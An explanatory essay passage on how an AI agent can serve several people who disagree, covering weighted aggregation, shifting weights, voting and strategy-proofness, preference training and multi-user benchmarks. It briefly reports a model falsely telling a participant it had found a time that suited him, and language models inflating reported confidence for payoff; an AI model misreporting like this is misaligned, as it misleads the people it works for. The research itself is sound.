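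No fixed weight gives both Alice and Bob an expected 27, even if the robot breaks ties by colour. At $r = 2/3$, giving Alice the whole cake and splitting it score the same, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. If it gives Alice a red cake and splits a green one, she expects 29 and Bob expects 18. Bob can never expect more than 20 at this weight, because the robot never gives him more than half the cake. The same limit applies to Alice at $r = 1/3$.

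The robot can carry out the bet by multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave to what it has seen. Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

| Action after a red cake | Score with 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with 0.45 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 13.5 |
| Split | 20 | 10 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 1.5 |

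After a green cake the numbers are reversed and Bob gets all of it. In general, Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that, after any observations $o$, the agent takes an action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1 P_1(o)\, E_1[U_1 \mid o, a] + w_2 P_2(o)\, E_2[U_2 \mid o, a].$$

$P_1(o)$ is the probability that the first principal's prior assigned to the observations so far, $o$, given the agent's actions. $E_1[U_1 \mid o, a]$ is that principal's expected utility if the agent takes action $a$ and then continues with the policy. The agent calculates it from the first principal's own beliefs, updated on $o$. The second principal's terms are defined the same way, and the result extends to any number of principals.

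To see where the probabilities come from, consider the moment before the agent starts. The principals can agree to choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a shape without dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises $w_1 E_1[U_1] + w_2 E_2[U_2]$ for some fixed weights. Each expected utility is a sum over what the agent might observe:

$$E_1[U_1] = \sum_o P_1(o)\, E_1[U_1 \mid o].$$

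The part of the total for an observation $o$ thus multiplies Alice's utility by $P_1(o)$ and Bob's by $P_2(o)$. An observation changes only the weights on utility judged after it, not the weights on utility judged in advance. If the priors are the same, $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are equal and drop out of the comparison, which leaves Harsanyi's formula.

A disagreement doesn't always change what the agent does. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, which is less than they would get from splitting the cake. The bet is better only if each is more than two-thirds sure. But even small differences in belief can shift the weights a lot over many observations. If one principal gives probability 0.6 to each of ten independent events that happen and the other gives 0.4, weights that started equal end at about 58 to 1 in favour of the first. A principal who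 gave an event no chance permanently loses all weight if it happens.

The same arithmetic applies to Ana and Ben. If Ana is 90% sure that a security test will succeed and Ben is 90% sure that it will fail, they can tell the agent to launch in March if the test succeeds and in June if it fails. Each then expects 9, compared with 7 from an April launch. Critch and Russell expect such implicit bets in contracts between parties who disagree.

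### What the bet requires

Bob agreed to the bet before anyone saw the cake. When it turns out to be red, he gets nothing, so he would do better if the robot ignored the agreement and split the cake. In a shared channel, he could tell it to. If the agent would obey, the bet isn't binding, and Alice has no reason to let him have the cake if it is green in return for getting it herself if it is red. Critch and Russell accept that their result matters only if the principals stay willing to uphold the agreement after the bets are settled. They leave open the case where principals can still steer the agent while it works, as they can in almost every workplace product. For the agreement to hold there, someone would have to record it where neither Ana nor Ben can change it alone.

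The result also assumes that the principals still disagree even though each knows the other's prior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Most people who learn that a colleague is 90% sure of the opposite will want to know why. If Bob has looked into the cake box, the bet just lets him take Alice's half. Critch (2017) calls the assumption unrealistic when one party has seen things that the other hasn't, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work. He suggests that Alice might trade some of her weight for Bob's information in such cases.

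An agent that adopts people's probabilities can be wrong even when they all agree. Philippe Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) gives an example. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball will think this unlikely, because the other ball was probably black, and someone who drew a black ball will think it likely for the same reason. If both people call it unlikely, both must have drawn white balls, so the total is two, which is even. An observer who adopts their shared opinion will wrongly conclude that the total is probably odd. An agent can avoid this error by asking people what they have seen before it uses their probabilities, as far as it is allowed to share what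 they tell it.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Suppose Alice and Bob have told each other everything and still disagree about the cake's colour. Let $q$ be any probability that the cake is red. Under the bet, Alice gets $30q$ on average and Bob gets $30(1-q)$, which total 30, against 40 if they split the cake. For both to do better than half a cake each, $q$ would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/3. The bet therefore leaves at least one of them worse off on average for any single value of $q$, and they both favour it only because they assign different probabilities to red.

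Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. In his main example, the people of a small, poor country all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the country's old way of life and expect a flood of foreign goods and people to end it. Others value the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra traffic and convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, because an outsider who relies on people's judgement has to rely on their reasons, and here those reasons conflict. The organisation may still decide to build, but it needs its own reasons for doing so.

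Pitis raises a similar objection to a bargaining method by Desai and colleagues. The method produces a worse outcome for the group when the agent has better information than its principals, so Pitis would rather see effort go into bringing people's probabilities together.

The first argument on the other side is autonomy. Alice and Bob are adults who understand the bet, and a robot that refuses it puts its own judgment above theirs. Critch and Russell also have a different purpose from Mongin, which is to make a shared AI system attractive enough to rivals, including nations, that they don't race to build separate ones. Each rival will judge the offer by its own beliefs. Mongin's argument doesn't rebut this point about incentives, but it is a reason against using the same rule in an office where people already share an agent and nobody is threatening to leave.

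Mongin also applies the objection to cases without uncertainty, such as two groups who expect the same consequences from the bridge but like different ones. This seems less convincing, because colleagues often want a meeting moved to Tuesday for different reasons, and an assistant has no grounds to refuse them. The cake example is different because one of the two people will turn out to be wrong about a fact.

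Mongin had earlier proved a theorem about agents that have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. When people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, such an agent can, under some technical conditions, follow every unanimous preference only by copying one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger unanimity requirement, it can't do so at all. Critch and Russell avoid this result by giving the agent a separate set of beliefs for each principal. Economists of what Mongin calls the ex post school instead drop the requirement that the agent follow unanimous preferences about uncertain prospects. They combine people's utilities for outcomes and use a single set of probabilities, so with equal weights the robot splits the cake.

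Their approach doesn't settle where the agent's own probabilities come from. That is a serious omission for a language model, which may have less information about the security test than either Ana or Ben. Even so, pooling what people know and keeping each person's weight fixed looks like the better default for a workplace agent. If an agent quietly gave more and more priority to whoever had predicted well, it would be hard to distinguish from one that simply favored that person. If Ana and Ben want to bet on the test, they can write "March if it succeeds, June if it fails" into their instructions, where both can see it.

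### When one person is more patient

Fixed weights also fail when people agree on all the facts but differ in patience. A discount factor is the number by which a person multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose Ana's is 0.9 a week and Ben's is 0.5, and the agent weights them equally. It can deliver something worth 10 to each of them on a certain date, or something worth 14 to each a week later.

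| When the agent compares them | 10 on the date | 14 a week after it |
|---|---|---|
| On the date | 10 | 14 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 9.8 |
| One week before | 10 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 7 | 14 × (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 7.42 |

A week before the date, the agent plans to wait for the 14, but when the date arrives it takes the 10. Nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind, since Ana would always wait and Ben never would. The agent reverses because Ben's contribution to the total shrinks faster with delay than Ana's. When both options are far in the future, almost all the remaining value is hers, so the group looks patient. When the choice is about today, Ben's value counts in full, and the total favours taking the 10.

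Jackson and Yariv (2011) make the same point in *Collective Dynamic Choice* with a couple named Constantine and Patience. They prove that a weighted sum of people's utilities favors the present in this way whenever their discount factors differ. They also claim that any method of combining utilities is time inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't just follow one person.

Pitis shows how bad the result can be with an example in which an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day it is chosen and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Work and play could be the interests of two people or two goals of one person.

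| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play on the first day and work every day after that. But an agent with fixed weights repeats the same calculation each day and gets the same answer, so it plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

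Pitis turns this into an impossibility theorem. In reinforcement learning, a reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action, not on how the agent got there. If people's discount factors may differ, no Markovian way of combining their rewards satisfies all of the expected-utility axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's. The intuition is that if Ana finds two plans equally good and Ben doesn't, only Ben's preference can decide between them, so the group has to discount the future at his rate. If Ben is indifferent and Ana isn't, the group has to discount at her rate, and it can't meet both requirements when the rates differ.

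The way out again is to let the weights move. If $w_i$ is a person's starting weight and $\gamma_i$ their discount factor, the agent should after $t$ steps use weights in proportion to

$$w_i\, \gamma_i^{\,t}.$$

In Ana and Ben's case, equal weights become 0.9 and 0.5 after a week, or about 0.64 and 0.36 once rescaled to add up to 1. Waiting for the 14 is then worth 14 × (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5), or about 10.6, so the agent keeps to its plan. The discount factor changes the weights here, as the probability of the observation did in the cake example. In both cases the agent has to keep track of more than the present situation, though Pitis shows that one extra number per principal is enough. An agent that reads the latest messages and weighs everyone equally each time has no such number, and will return to play.

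Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, derived the same weights in reply to Jackson and Yariv. They argue that the claimed impossibility mixes up two requirements. Time consistency means that the plan that is best today is still best tomorrow. Time invariance means that the group ranks future plans the same way whatever the date. The two go together for a single person with a constant discount factor, but a group whose members differ in patience can have either one but not both. Millner and Heal appear to be right, which makes Jackson and Yariv's result narrower than the word "necessity" in their subtitle suggests.

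The distinction also affects how to read the laboratory evidence. Jackson and Yariv had people choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the choosers favored the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that each choice in Jackson and Yariv's 2014 experiments of this kind was a one-off. An experimenter has to let time pass and ask again to see whether someone abandons a plan.

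Shifting weights reduce Ben's influence over time, and after ten weeks Ana's weight is about 357 times his. Millner and Heal defend shifting weights with a story about twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who returned ten years later with fresh equal weights would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unfair. By the same logic, Ben has no grounds for complaint if the early decisions favoured him. But if the agent had no quick rewards to give him in the first weeks, he gets little in return for his lost influence.

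The defence is also weaker when the people change. Pitis warns against tying a later generation to its ancestors' preferences and proposes a compromise, historical discounting, in which the agent gradually replaces the old weights with current ones. In a version of the work-and-play problem where tastes change, an agent that starts afresh every day scores 2.635 by the first day's standards. One that mixes in 10% of the current weights at each step scores 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.200, and still eventually adapts to the new tastes. It therefore makes sense to count from the start of a project if the team is fixed, but a channel that people keep joining and leaving needs some kind of reset.

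### Four rules compared

Just under a third of Jackson and Yariv's subjects chose as if they cared only about the total. The rest also gave some weight to how unequally people fared, and several rules account for inequality more directly than a sum does. Suppose a contractor offers four ways to divide ten days between a sales demo for Ana and tests for Ben. Each person's utility is their gain over not hiring the contractor, in whatever units they report.

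| Demo days and test days | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 12 | 2 | **14** | 2 | 24 |
| 5 and 5 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 5 | **40** |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | **6** | 36 |

Strict priority for Ana picks the first plan, and Ben's wishes would matter only if two plans were equally good for her. An equally weighted sum picks the second. The Nash product, which John Nash proposed for bargaining problems, multiplies the two gains and picks the third. Maximin, which makes the worse-off person as well off as possible, picks the fourth. No plan is better for both people than another, so Pareto-optimality can't narrow the choice. As Critch notes, even a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal.

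The rules also need different information about how one person's utility compares with another's.

| Rule | Comparison between people that it needs | A change that alters its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | None, only an order of precedence | Putting Ben first |
| Weighted sum | How a gain for Ana compares with a gain for Ben | Tripling Ben's numbers: it picks 4 and 6 |
| Maximin | Which of them is worse off | Adding 5 to Ben's numbers: it picks 5 and 5 |
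| Nash product | None, but it needs each person's outcome without a deal | Giving Ben a fallback worth 4: it picks 4 and 6 |

Adding 5 to all of Ben's numbers raises the sum for every plan equally, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking by Nash product also stays the same if all his numbers are tripled, because every product triples. That makes the Nash product attractive when two people's numbers have no common unit. But it favours whoever can more easily walk away. If Ben has a fallback worth 4, he gains only 1 from the third plan and 2 from the fourth. The products are then 8 and 12, which favours the fourth plan, where Ana loses a demo day.

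Designers sometimes try to avoid comparing people's utilities by rescaling them so that each person's worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. This still compares people, because it treats the gap between worst and best as equally important to everyone. The agent's choice also depends on which options are listed. With the four plans above, the rescaled sum is highest for the plan worth 8 to Ana and 2 to Ben. If someone adds a fifth plan worth −50 to Ana and 0 to Ben, which neither would choose, the differences between Ana's other plans become very small on the new scale, and the agent switches to the plan worth 4 to Ana and 6 to Ben.

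In a single decision, these rules differ less than they seem to. A weighted sum picks the first plan if Ana's weight is above 0.67, the second between 0.43 and 0.67, the third between 0.33 and 0.43, and the fourth below 0.33. So each of the other rules makes the same choice here as a weighted sum with some set of weights. The rules differ over a series of decisions. Maximin, for instance, keeps moving weight to whoever would do worse. Maximin and the Nash product violate the independence axiom when chance is involved, so they can lead an agent to flip a coin and then reject the result.

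Strict priority suits decisions for which the company has already named an owner. It also doesn't require numbers, which the agent rarely has. But it lets Ana keep her last two demo days for a gain of 1 even though they would be worth 2 to Ben, assuming the units are comparable. A weighted sum works well where gains and losses are measured in hours or money. Maximin is better for setting a minimum that no one should fall below than as a rule for everything, because it can make one person much worse off to help the other slightly.

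For joint owners with a clear fallback, the Nash product is a reasonable choice. If Ana and Ben can't agree on a launch, the date stays open, which is worth 2 to each. March and June would each leave one of them with less than 2, so the Nash product selects April. Equal weights and maximin also select April, so the agent can propose it without anyone having to decide which rule is right. When the rules disagree, as they do about the contractor, the agent would do better to show Ana and Ben the four plans and let them choose. All of this assumes that the reported utilities are accurate, but Ben has an obvious motive to triple the ones he reports.

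## Finding out what several people want

Ben gains by tripling his numbers only because Ana wants something else. An agent with one user can usually take that user's reports at face value. The user has no reason to lie to an assistant trying to give them what they want, and if they forget to mention a constraint, they suffer the result and can correct it. In a group, one person's forgotten constraint can spoil a meeting for everyone, and someone who exaggerates can get a better slot at a colleague's expense.

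### Noticing who has not answered

One scenario in Muses-Bench tests whether an agent can collect everyone's constraints before it schedules a meeting. In half of the 216 cases, the simulated participants state their availability at the start, and in the other half they withhold some constraints until the agent asks. The agent talks with them over several turns and then announces a time. Yang and colleagues count a case as a success if that time satisfies the constraints of everyone who has to attend.

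GLM-5.3 succeeded most often, in 80.1% of cases, followed by Gemini-3.5-Flash at 73.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 69.4%. GLM-5.3's rate was 85.2% when people volunteered everything and 75.0% when it had to ask. Success also fell as groups grew towards 20 people.

Llama-3-70B reached only 22.9% and often committed too early. In one transcript, it proposes Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Rupert replies that he can do only 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of system maintenance, and Oliver offers 11:00 or 13:00. The model could have asked the other four about 11:00, but it tells Rupert that it has found a time that works for him too and books 10:30.

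Yang and colleagues then ran the same cases with one organiser, who used the participants' calendars to answer for everybody. The constraints, the required attendees and the timing of disclosures stayed the same. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | All speak, full disclosure | Organiser, full disclosure | All speak, partial disclosure | Organiser, partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
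| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4 | 89.7 | 59.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 94.4 | 56.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 76.9 | 50.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 85.9 |

With a single organiser, success rose by 15 to 32 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty, more than drawing out missing information. That seems broadly right, but some of the gain may come from the absence of negotiation. The simulated participants had instructions to negotiate, whereas an organiser who reads from calendars doesn't hold out for a favourite slot.

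The absolute success rates depend heavily on which model plays the participants. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3. When Yang and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o-mini instead, success fell by 3 to 28 points for the three models they retested, and Qwen3-30B went from best of the three to worst. Qwen3-30B's success rate also differs within the paper, at 47.5% in the main results and about 70% in the baseline for the organiser comparison. A lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence for choosing one model over another to manage a team's shared calendar.

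*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces PeopleJoin, an earlier benchmark in which the agent must also work out whom to ask. Its fictitious organisations have 2 to 20 simulated employees, who each hold one document. An employee asks the agent a question, and the agent searches short, sometimes misleading descriptions of colleagues, then messages them one at a time. In 22% of the 500 questions, the person who supposedly has the information knows only who does. In 25%, two people each hold half of a table, and in 9% nobody has the answer.

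The best agent, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, scored 54.8 out of 100 for correct answers. An agent that sent everybody the user's question word for word scored 34.6, although it exchanged more messages. It probably scored lower because someone with half a table can't answer a question about the whole table. Jhamtani et al. examined 40 of the best agent's imperfect answers. In half of them the agent hadn't contacted everyone relevant, and in a quarter it had asked such a clumsy or narrow question that a colleague wrongly concluded they had nothing to offer.

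These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. PeopleJoin also has a single principal, because the colleagues only supply information and have no goals of their own. However, its simulation proved more reliable than the one in Muses-Bench. When a real person played one of the colleagues in 100 of the questions, the agent scored 50, compared with 44 when all the colleagues were simulated.

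Ordinary software can prevent the worst of these errors. It can keep a list of required attendees, record each person's answer, and block the invitation until everyone's answer fits the proposed time. The model would still have to turn Rupert's remark about maintenance into an entry on that list, but it could no longer send the invitation without an answer recorded for him.

### When exaggeration pays

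Such a list records what people say, which may not be true. Suppose the agent asks Ana and Ben to score two meeting slots and books the one with the higher total.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true value | 10 | 6 |
| Ben's true value | 3 | 8 |
| Total if both are honest | 13 | **14** |
| Ana's false report | 10 | 0 |
| Total if Ana lies | **13** | 8 |

If both are honest, Tuesday wins 14 to 13. If Ana reports 0 for Tuesday, Monday wins. She then gets 10 instead of 6, Ben gets 3 instead of 8, and the true total falls from 14 to 13. Capping the scores at 10 doesn't solve the problem, because if both people exaggerate as far as the cap allows, each slot totals 10 and the agent can't tell who cares more.

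With two slots, the agent can remove the incentive by asking for votes instead of scores. For example, it could book Tuesday unless both people vote for Monday. Neither can then gain by voting against their own preference, so the rule is strategy-proof. But votes don't show how much each person cares, so the meeting would still be on Tuesday even if Monday were worth 100 to Ana.

A third slot brings the problem back. Say Carla joins, each person votes for one slot, and ties go to the earliest slot. Ana votes for Monday, Ben for Tuesday and Carla for Wednesday, so the agent books Monday, which Carla likes least. If she instead votes for Tuesday, her second choice, Tuesday wins by two votes to one.

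Changing the voting rule does not, in general, stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about rules that pick one option from people's reported rankings. If people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, a rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting must always pick the same person's favourite.

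The theorem implies that someone can gain by lying in some situation, but that situation may be rare. Carla also has to know how the others will vote. In a shared channel she often does, because she can see their answers when she writes hers. The agent can make lying harder by collecting the answers in private.

### Learning from what people do

An agent can also learn what people want by watching their choices instead of asking. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose payoffs it doesn't know and learns them from that person's behaviour. With one person, both sides want the same result, so the person has an incentive to teach honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people with different payoffs. Each person first does some work for their own benefit, while the robot watches and infers their payoffs. The robot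 then acts to maximise the sum of those payoffs.

Once people know that a robot learns what they want from their behaviour, some of them have a reason to exaggerate how much they like something. Fickinger and colleagues show that the 1978 version of Gibbard's theorem, which covers rules involving chance, applies to this setting if people care only about what the robot does later. They also wrote a program that quickly works out the most misleading behaviour in a small grid world, so designers can't rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

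What can keep people honest is the cost of acting against their own interests. Person $i$ chooses a demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i}))\big].$$

$R_i(\tau_i)$ is the reward from the person's own work, $\tau_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's demonstrations, and $g$ gives the robot's behaviour after it has seen them all. The number $\beta$ is the weight of a person's own work relative to the robot's. Fickinger and colleagues call a game collegial if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. When rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, the exact condition is

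$$\beta > M.$$

Everyone then has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, under any rule the robot might follow. If rewards need not be whole numbers, the condition is $\beta > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best.

For a single choice, this is because a misleading demonstration loses at least $\beta\gamma$ and can gain at most $M$ from the robot. In a task with several steps, the robot's work could be worth up to $M$ at every step, so the condition seems to require $M$ to bound the reward for the whole task.

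Suppose Wednesday is worth 10 to Carla, Tuesday 6 and Monday 0. Instead of voting, each person first holds their own team's meeting in a slot of their choice, and the agent books the joint meeting in the most popular slot. Carla can move the joint meeting from Monday to Tuesday only by holding her own on Tuesday. She then loses $4\beta$ on her own meeting and gains 6 on the joint one, so lying pays only if $\beta$ is below 1.5. The general condition for honesty is stricter. It requires a $\beta$ above 10/4, or 2.5, if nobody has a smaller gap between slots or a larger reward than she does.

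In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) express the condition as a number of turns. Suppose the agent infers each person's preference from the slot they choose most often. To mislead it, Carla must pick Tuesday in at least half of her $T$ turns, so she loses at least $2T$. One later decision by the agent is worth at most 10 to her, so more than five turns are enough to keep her honest. But if the agent sets a slot for 50 weekly meetings, the same reasoning requires more than 250 turns. People adopt agents to do less of the work themselves, which makes $\beta$ smaller.

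Even a weaker incentive to be honest reduces the number of cases in which lying helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters and three options, with ties broken at random. A person could gain by lying for a third of all possible utilities if only the robot's choice matters, but for only a ninth if the person's own work matters just as much.

Even honest behaviour doesn't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose Ana would hold her own meeting on Monday and Ben would hold his on Tuesday. Ben would choose Tuesday whether it was worth 8 to him or 4, but the better slot for a joint meeting depends on that number. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so that everyone gradually reveals a full ranking. Rankings still don't show strength of preference, so the best possible total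 value can exceed what their method achieves. With $m$ options, it does so by a factor that grows no faster than $\sqrt{m \log m}$.

### What the other remedies cost

If the options lie on a line, the agent can choose the median. Suppose Ana wants to launch in March and Ben in June, and each likes a date less the further it is from their favourite, which economists call single-peaked preferences. If the company's default of April counts as a third vote, the agent picks April, the middle date. Ana can't pull the launch forward by asking for January, because April would still be in the middle. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that rules of this kind are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

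Preferences over meeting times are often not single-peaked. Someone who teaches from ten until three may be happy to meet at nine or four but unable to meet at noon. Fickinger and colleagues also doubt that people's rewards in real tasks have a single peak.

Letting a randomly chosen person decide is strategy-proof for any number of options, but it never produces a compromise. Ana would pick March and Ben would pick June, so each would have an expected utility of 5, whereas April would give each of them 7.

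Payments can keep people honest while still taking into account how strong their preferences are. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss that their report causes others. In the example with two slots, the agent would choose Tuesday if it heard only from Ben. If Ana's lie moves the meeting to Monday, Ben loses 5, so she pays 5 and keeps 5 of her 10. If she reports honestly, the meeting stays on Tuesday, which is worth 6 to her, and she pays nothing. Ben's honest report moves the meeting from Monday to Tuesday, so Ana loses 4. He pays 4 and keeps 4 of his 8, which is more than the 3 he would get from Monday.

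Few offices would charge Ben for a meeting slot, and a charge would matter less to a well-paid manager than to an intern. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) say in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that payments are often impractical. Payments make more sense when people already have budgets for what the agent hands out, such as computing time. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies this kind of resource allocation when people only say which of two allocations they prefer, without putting a number on each.

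| Remedy | What people report | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote between two options | The one they prefer | A way to narrow the choice to two | Ignores how much anyone cares |
| Median | Their favourite | Options on a line and single-peaked preferences | Ignores how much anyone cares |
| Random person decides | Their favourite | Trust in the draw | Passes over compromises |
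| VCG payments | A value for each option | Values in money and consent to charges | Favours people with more money |
| Watching people act | Nothing | Choices of their own that matter enough | Slow, and shows rankings at most |

A rule that removes the incentive to lie can lower the total more than the lie would. Ana's lie reduced the total from 14 to 13, whereas letting a random person choose the launch date reduces it from 14 to 10. For everyday scheduling, asking for honest scores and tolerating some exaggeration seems better. Rules that remove the incentive are worth the lower total when the stakes are high or the same people will face the same decision many times.

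### Training on feedback from people who disagree

Developers face the same problem when they train a model on the judgments of many raters. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), if the raters want different things, fitting one reward to their judgments works like a Borda count. A Borda count scores each option by how often it beats the others. Raters who know this can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

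Kleine Buening and colleagues show that when one rater misreports their preferences, the trained model can, in the worst case, have almost no value for the group, even though a very good model was available. In their example, a rater who disagrees with all the others claims to care intensely about a feature that actually matters to nobody.

They also prove that, with $k$ raters and no further assumptions, any training method that is safe from such lies (strategy-proof) achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case. This follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. A strategy-proof method must either follow one fixed rater, whose favourite may be useless to the rest, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be useless to everyone.

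With extra assumptions, a method based on medians can do better. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of a reply, such as its formality, and takes the median for each feature. If three raters give formality weights of 1, 2 and −1, the average is 0.67 and the median is 1. If the third rater reports −100 instead, the average drops to about −32 and the median stays at 1. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. A rater can still gain slightly by lying, but the gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

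The method assumes that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can change each feature without affecting the others. The guarantee also requires many raters and many comparisons from each, so it does not cover a team of three or a large pool of raters who each judge only a handful of replies.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each request as a choice between two replies and lets people vote on it. The vote uses only which reply each person prefers, so exaggeration has no effect. This extends the safe vote between Monday and Tuesday to a long series of choices. It has the same weakness, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

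Training can lose this information even when nobody lies. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that a person with utilities between 0 and 1 prefers reply A to reply B with probability

$$\sigma\big(\lambda\,(u(A) - u(B))\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in preference training, and a larger $\lambda$ means people more reliably pick the reply they prefer.

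Suppose $\lambda$ is 5. Reply A has a utility of 1 for 40% of users and 0 for the rest. Reply B has a utility of 0 for that 40% and 0.4 for the other 60%. The average utility is 0.4 for A and 0.24 for B. But the 40% choose A 99% of the time and the 60% choose B 88% of the time, so A wins only 47% of comparisons. Standard preference training therefore gives B the higher reward, although A's average utility is two-thirds higher. The comparisons understate how much A's supporters gain because the rate at which they choose A can't exceed 100%.

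Gölz and colleagues define an alignment method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. In this example the ratio is about 1.7. Standard preference training has a distortion of at least about $\lambda$, even with unlimited data. Developers usually also keep the trained model close to the original, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with $\lambda$ or have no upper limit, depending on which pairs of replies people compare.

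An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the policy to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against its strongest rival, which limits the distortion to about $\lambda/2$. No method can guarantee lower distortion if each user makes only one comparison. For $\lambda = 5$, the exact lower bound is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 40% of the achievable average. These figures describe the worst populations Gölz and colleagues could construct and don't measure any deployed model.

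Developers can recover some of the lost information if they record who made each comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that maximising average reward reliably and without wasting data requires individual reward models, which take a lot of resources to train and store. An agent that serves three colleagues could probably model each of them. But if a method gives more weight to stronger preferences, people have a reason to overstate theirs.

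### Evidence of gaming

The theorems assume that people lie whenever it benefits them, but don't show how often people actually do. Fickinger and colleagues point to one real case of users gaming a shared system. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, learned from users' messages, and in less than 24 hours a group of pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it large numbers of extreme messages. This is weak evidence about how people treat a shared assistant at work, because Tay's users were strangers with nothing to lose, whereas colleagues have to work together the next day. Ana, for example, may not want Ben to find out that she was free on Tuesday.

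People may also have their own agents report what they want. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether language models exaggerate in a related situation. Each model gave an answer and its confidence in it, then reported its confidence again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being among the most confident, models reported confidence 0.218 higher than under neutral conditions, and 95.8% of the eligible ones moved above the cutoff. A scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still moved above the cutoff.

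The models reported confidence, not preferences, and their prompt described the payoffs. Even so, if Ana's agent knows that the highest total wins, it might exaggerate her preferences without her asking.

Lies about availability are easier to catch than lies about preferences. If Ana says she is busy on Tuesday, an agent with access to her calendar can check. But if Ben asks the agent why Ana can't meet on Tuesday, the reason may be a medical appointment that she never meant him to know about.

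## Deciding what may be told to whom

Ben can plan around Ana's absence on Tuesday without knowing why she is away. An assistant with one user rarely has to separate what the user needs to know from other information, because telling them more can at worst waste their time. Designers make the same assumption about shared agents when they connect one agent to everybody's calendars, files and messages and expect its decisions to improve. With several users, extra information can embarrass one of them and sometimes leave all of them worse off.

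### Why one person can't lose by knowing more

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard argument in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose Ana sets the launch date alone. A March launch is worth 10 to her if a security test succeeds and 0 if it fails, and an April launch is worth 7 either way. She thinks success and failure equally likely. If she must choose before the test, March has an expected value of 5, so she picks April and gets 7. If she sees the result first, she picks March after a success and April after a failure, and expects 8.5. In general,

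$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid o]\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

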